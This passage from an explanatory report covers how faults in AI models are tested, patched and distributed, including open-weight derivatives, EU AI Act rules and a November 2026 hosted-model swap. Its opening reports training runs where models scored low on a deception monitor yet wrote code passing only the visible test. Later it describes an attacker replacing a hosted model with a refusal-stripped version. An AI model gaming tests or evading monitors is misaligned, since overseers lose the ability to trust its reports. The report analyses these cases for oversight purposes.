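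Hochberg's model has not been tested on the training of real language models, but a reanalysis of 266 published training runs shows why monitor scores can't replace tests of behaviour. The runs trained models to write code, with a penalty when a monitor of the model's internal activity detected deception. The final model had a low deception score in 119 runs, but in 75 of those, its code passed the test the model could see more than ten percentage points more often than it passed all the tests. Of the 119 runs, 67 also passed a second internal check, and 33 of those still had such a gap. The penalties did some good, since gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 separate runs without a penalty but in only 13 of the 90 with the strongest penalty.

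The next table shows who can run each check. "Assessors" are outsiders working inside the company, if their agreement gives them the necessary access.

| Check | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original failure | Developer, deployer, researcher or user with the same prompt and tools | Anyone with the patched copy |
| Try varied prompts | Developer, deployer, researcher | Anyone with the patched copy |
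| Copy contexts from the training data | Developer, assessors; a deployer for examples it supplied | Anyone who has the examples |
| Search internal activity | Developer, assessors | Anyone who can run the weights |
| Measure over-refusal | Developer, researcher; a deployer on its own customers' questions | Anyone with the patched copy |
| Measure general ability | Developer, deployer, researcher | Anyone with the patched copy |
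| Test independently | Anyone in the rows above except the patch's author | Anyone except the patch's author |

A user can reproduce a failure a few times but will rarely collect 3,000 answers. A deployer is often the best tester of over-refusal because it has its customers' real questions, which a developer may never see. Outside testers of a closed model also need the exact version number and, ideally, access to both the old and new versions so they can ask each the same questions.

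If the developer announced a fix for the paracetamol fault, the pharmacy chain could run most of these checks itself. It could repeat the original conversation, rephrase the question as packing lists and shopping baskets, and count how often the new version refused harmless questions. But it would have to rely on the developer, or an assessor with access to the training data, to search the training examples for the contexts most likely to bring the fault back.

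## Who must supply a fix, and how it reaches the copies in use

A fix has no effect until it reaches the copies people are using. Copies of a closed model run on the developer's machines or those of a few cloud hosts, so the developer can arrange to replace them centrally. If the weights are published, copies may run on computers the developer doesn't know about, and whoever runs each copy has to install the fix.

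Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but people could have kept using and sharing their copies. Central delivery also has gaps, such as older versions that developers keep selling, but the developer can close them.

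### How corrected weights spread

The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but can't make anyone download them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4.1 Flash on 9 September 2026 and published new weights for it on 17 October. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, recommends the October weights. They have a separate name, but nothing else about the model is different, so an operator only has to change the name in a command to switch. The guide still lists the launch weights, though, and a program set to load them will keep loading them. DeepSeek presented this update as an improvement in ability, not a repair, but a repair published the same way would also depend on operators changing the name.

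Many people use open-weight models through a host, which can replace the weights for all its customers at once. But several companies may host the same model, and the routing service OpenRouter sends each request to one of them, according to its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. If only some hosts installed corrected weights, an OpenRouter customer could get the repaired model for one question and the faulty one for the next.

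Derivatives are harder to fix because they don't inherit later corrections. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with weights *W*, adding a task vector *τ* to produce a derivative with weights *W* + *τ*. If the developer later adds a correction *c* to the original, the derivative stays at *W* + *τ*. Its publisher can repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, which requires the training examples, or try *W* + *τ* + *c*, but this merge may weaken the correction or damage the skill that the fine-tuning added. A removable adapter like the one Han and Takahashi designed can serve many derivatives of one original, but each operator still has to attach it and test the result.

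Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its derivatives, revoke them or send them a safety update, and that testing the original reveals little about how the derivatives behave. They conclude that the most capable models should never be available for public download. Their description is slightly overstated for derivatives on a public repository, since the developer can find many of those and contact their publishers.

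### Tracing the derivatives

Hugging Face lets publishers tag a model with the name of the one it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to build family trees from data on 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains the original and 146 derivatives across five generations. The original has 18 direct descendants, of which five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own, and most of the family comes from those two. If IBM found a fault in the original, it could use the tree to identify the publishers of the derivatives and notify them.

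Such a list will have gaps. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, a 2026 study of model lineage, had to combine several kinds of metadata because publishers often leave individual fields incomplete. Copies that businesses keep on their own machines don't appear in the repository.

Warnings can also fail to reach people who use derivatives of a model. A warning usually goes in the model card, a page that describes a model's uses and limitations, but only 67% of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had a card. Derivatives tended to have shorter cards than the models they came from, and their publishers relied more on templates and automatically generated text. A developer could therefore add a warning about medical advice to its own model's card, and that warning might never appear on the card of a derivative that a pharmacy downloads.

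Finding the newest version can be difficult too. Publishers often create a separate repository for each release instead of keeping all versions in one place, according to *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024). About 10% of the 141 major versions the study could map had a missing predecessor. Someone looking at an old release may likewise see no sign that a newer one exists.

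### How many people install a fix

No one seems to have published a count of how many operators replace misbehaving weights with corrected ones. The closest evidence is about security flaws in model files and in the software that runs them.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public database had flagged as unsafe. Many of them came in file formats that can run hidden code when someone loads the model. Despite the warnings, 3,757 of the flagged models appeared in more than 21,000 places in public code on GitHub. One of them, a small sentiment classifier, had 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to a safer format. These figures show that many references remain after a public warning, but they probably overstate the danger, because a name in a file doesn't prove that anyone still runs the model, and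 the most frequently mentioned model exists only for software tests.

People are also slow to update the surrounding software. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-facing servers that ran Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. Each month from October 2025, a version released in 2024 was the second or third most common. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that people kept downloading old versions of Keras, a machine-learning library, after a release with critical security patches, but treats this as a hint, not proof.

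Some operators have good reasons to delay switching to a new version of a model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of hosted open-weight models in use at the same time. It suggests that a business may keep using a version after testing it and adjusting its prompts to suit it. The data are a snapshot, so they can't show how quickly users switch. A correction to a model's behaviour may spread even more slowly than a security patch, because it changes the model's answers and the business has to test them again.

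A simple calculation shows how much slow uptake matters. Suppose a model has 100 equally used derivatives, and a fault causes ten bad answers a month in each of them. Thirty publishers install a patch that halves the failures. The monthly total falls from 1,000 to

30 × 5 + 70 × 10 = 850

which is a drop of 15%. In general, the drop equals the share of failures that occur in patched copies times the share of those failures that the patch prevents, here 0.3 × 0.5. With the same uptake, even a perfect patch would prevent only 30% of the failures. If everyone had been using one hosted model instead, the developer could have halved the total with the imperfect patch.

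Real derivatives differ widely in popularity. If the 30 patched ones handled 80% of all requests, failures would fall by 40%, so a developer that can contact only a few publishers should start with those of the most popular derivatives. The publishers who install patches may also be the ones whose models need them least. If the 30 patched models had each produced only five bad answers a month before the patch, the monthly total across all derivatives would fall from 850 to 775, or about 9%.

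### Knowing which model is answering

A fix also has to stay in place, and customers of a host usually can't see which weights produce the responses they get. In November 2026, an attacker exploited this at Prime Intellect, which hosts open-weight models. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* says that the attacker replaced a running copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 01:24 UTC on 8 November with a publicly available version with its refusals removed. The replacement stayed in use until 06:35 on 10 November, a little over 53 hours. The table shows how the two versions responded to three standard sets of harmful requests.

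| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

Prime Intellect also ran one test on science questions and one on tool use and found no loss of ability, so a customer who checked only how well the model worked would have noticed nothing.

A customer could have detected the swap by regularly sending a few requests that the model ought to refuse. Suppose the customer sends five and raises an alarm if the model answers at least three. If the JailbreakBench rates hold and the answers are independent, the original would cause a false alarm less than once in 10,000 checks, and the replacement would escape detection about once in 100,000. The second figure assumes that all five requests reach the altered copy. The check would also miss a subtler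 change, such as bad advice about one medicine.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, OpenRouter had sent some of its customers' requests to the altered model and emailed those affected. The news became public when one of them, a software developer, posted the email, in which OpenRouter attributed the swap to an attacker with administrative access. Prime Intellect published its notice on 19 November, nine days after the swap ended. It has not disclosed how the attacker got in or how many requests the replacement answered.

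Prime Intellect contacted the affected customers and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review its answers from that period. But the company does not log requests, so customers who had not saved the answers could not review them.

A routing service is well placed to pass on such warnings because it knows which hosts received its customers' requests. OpenRouter did so again later that month, after security researchers found signs that some hosts had leaked customers' data or broken their own data policies. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that the company removed three hosts and notified all potentially affected customers, including those whose host had made no public statement.

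People who run their own copy of a model can check it more directly. A developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, and anyone can compare it with the hash of their own copy. If an attacker has changed even one weight, the hashes will almost certainly differ. But perhaps few people do this. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 files of code that used flagged models and found no sign that programmers were verifying where the models came from.

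Hosts can offer a similar check by using special hardware that signs a certificate identifying the running code. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that a customer's software can examine the certificate before sending a prompt, and that auditors can compare it with published code. The certificate would also have to cover the weights to catch a swap like the one at Prime Intellect. The hardware alone doesn't make a host trustworthy. One of the three hosts that OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which offers only hosting on such hardware.

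Developers' own unannounced changes can leave users equally unsure of what they are using. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets out questions for auditing how open a company is about these changes, including whether it discloses which version runs in its chatbot and whether it repeats and republishes its safety tests after an update. Without that information, a pharmacy chain that reads about a corrected version can't tell whether its assistant already uses it.

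### When a repairer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the developer that puts it on the market. These duties include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content. A company that only wants to repair someone else's model may worry that it will take on the same duties.

A company that patches another developer's model almost certainly won't become its new provider under the European Commission's guidelines. They treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The main indicator is how much computation the modification uses. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it must be more than a third of the computation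 used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 conversations of 500 text fragments each, and goes through them three times. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment:

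6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶

Even the lower of the two fallback thresholds, about 3.3 × 10²², is more than 400,000 times as high. Rewriting the prompt or adding a filter doesn't involve training the model.

A company that crossed the threshold would take on a provider's duties for its modification, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law would presume that the modified one did too, and the company would have to notify the Commission. The guidelines leave open whether a series of small changes counts together toward the threshold, so Orrick advises companies to keep track of them. Later fine-tuning by the original developer never legally creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so a patch counts as part of the existing model's lifecycle.

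The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744. Its main changes include new prohibited uses and later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, now in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It doesn't appear to have changed the test for modifiers, whose one-third threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act.

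CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the omnibus makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, solely responsible for overseeing systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This includes ChatGPT but not a pharmacy assistant built on another company's model.

### Who answers for a small change

Below the threshold, it is unclear who must ensure that a modified model complies with the Act. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider must. The likely exception is when a company markets the modified model under its own name. The Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider anything, so the provider could be responsible for a change it doesn't know about.

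Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. The 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that a tiny amount of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes a test that considers both the computation used and whether the change creates or increases a risk. A deployer would then have to examine the side effects of even a small repair.

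Hacker and Holweg also distinguish regulatory duties from liability for damage. They argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for harm caused by defects. They want both bodies of law to define a substantial change the same way, so that a company becomes a provider and a manufacturer at the same point.

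To find who caused a fault, they suggest keeping the original model and testing it alongside the modified one. If the original behaves well under standard conditions, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification or to the way the company used the model. This is a sensible starting point, but it could unfairly blame the deployer, because the original might give the same bad advice about paracetamol when asked about combining medicines, which a standard test may not cover. The comparison is fair only if both models get the questions, prompt and documents that led to the complaint.

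### What licences can require

A developer can fill some of these gaps by contract. Orrick recommends that providers require customers to report modifications, allow audits and pay any fines that result from their changes. Providers can also limit the kinds of fine-tuning they allow. A repair that the AI Act permits may still breach the provider's terms, so a deployer should check its contract first.

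Open-weight developers have less freedom to set such terms. The Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but only if the licence lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines allow specific safety terms that reasonably restrict dangerous uses, but don't define exactly which terms qualify. A clause requiring everyone to install safety updates might be acceptable, or it might disqualify the model from the exemption.

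Such a clause might also disappear as people modify the model. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tended to become more permissive from one generation to the next, sometimes in ways that departed from the original model's terms. A pharmacy chain could download a derivative under a simple open licence without learning that the original had conditions. A developer trying to enforce its conditions would first have to find the people breaking them.

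### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each actor should answer for the decisions it controls. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, repositories for showing where a model came from and keeping its files intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licence.

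His own project, Drupal, already divides responsibility this way. Its security team follows coordinated disclosure and tells site owners when to upgrade, and the owners decide whether to install the fix. The team controls how it handles reports of security holes but isn't responsible for what people do with their websites.

Buytaert concedes that an open-weight release can't be undone. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous. Bad advice about painkillers would not come close to meeting his standard, so for ordinary faults he relies on everyone down the chain to do their part.

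The main objection is that everyone may leave the job to someone else. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, warns that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" when many actors have different incentives, knowledge and control. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass between many actors in different countries, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable.

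Suppose the pharmacy chain runs a model that a stranger fine-tuned from the developer's original. The developer discovers the paracetamol fault and publishes corrected weights, which fix only the model it controls. The repository correctly lists the derivative's origin. The stranger could update the derivative but has lost interest in it. The chain could send questions about doses to a pharmacist, but nobody has told it about the fault. All four could have done something to protect the customer, but none has clearly broken a rule.

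Buytaert's principle works better for assigning blame afterwards than for getting someone to act in time, because whoever controls a copy may not know it is faulty. The Drupal comparison also fails because a site owner who reads an advisory has an upgrade to install, while the chain would have to wait for the stranger to repair the model or do it itself.

But Buytaert supports government rules for each actor rather than relying on goodwill alone, and such rules could include a duty to pass on warnings. They could require a developer to publish an advisory naming the affected versions, and the repository to display it on the page of every tagged derivative and send it to the publishers and anyone who had signed up for alerts. A deployer that received the warning would have to install a fix, restrict the assistant or switch it off. The warning would have reached the pharmacy chain if it had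 signed up, but not a business running an untagged copy from somewhere else.
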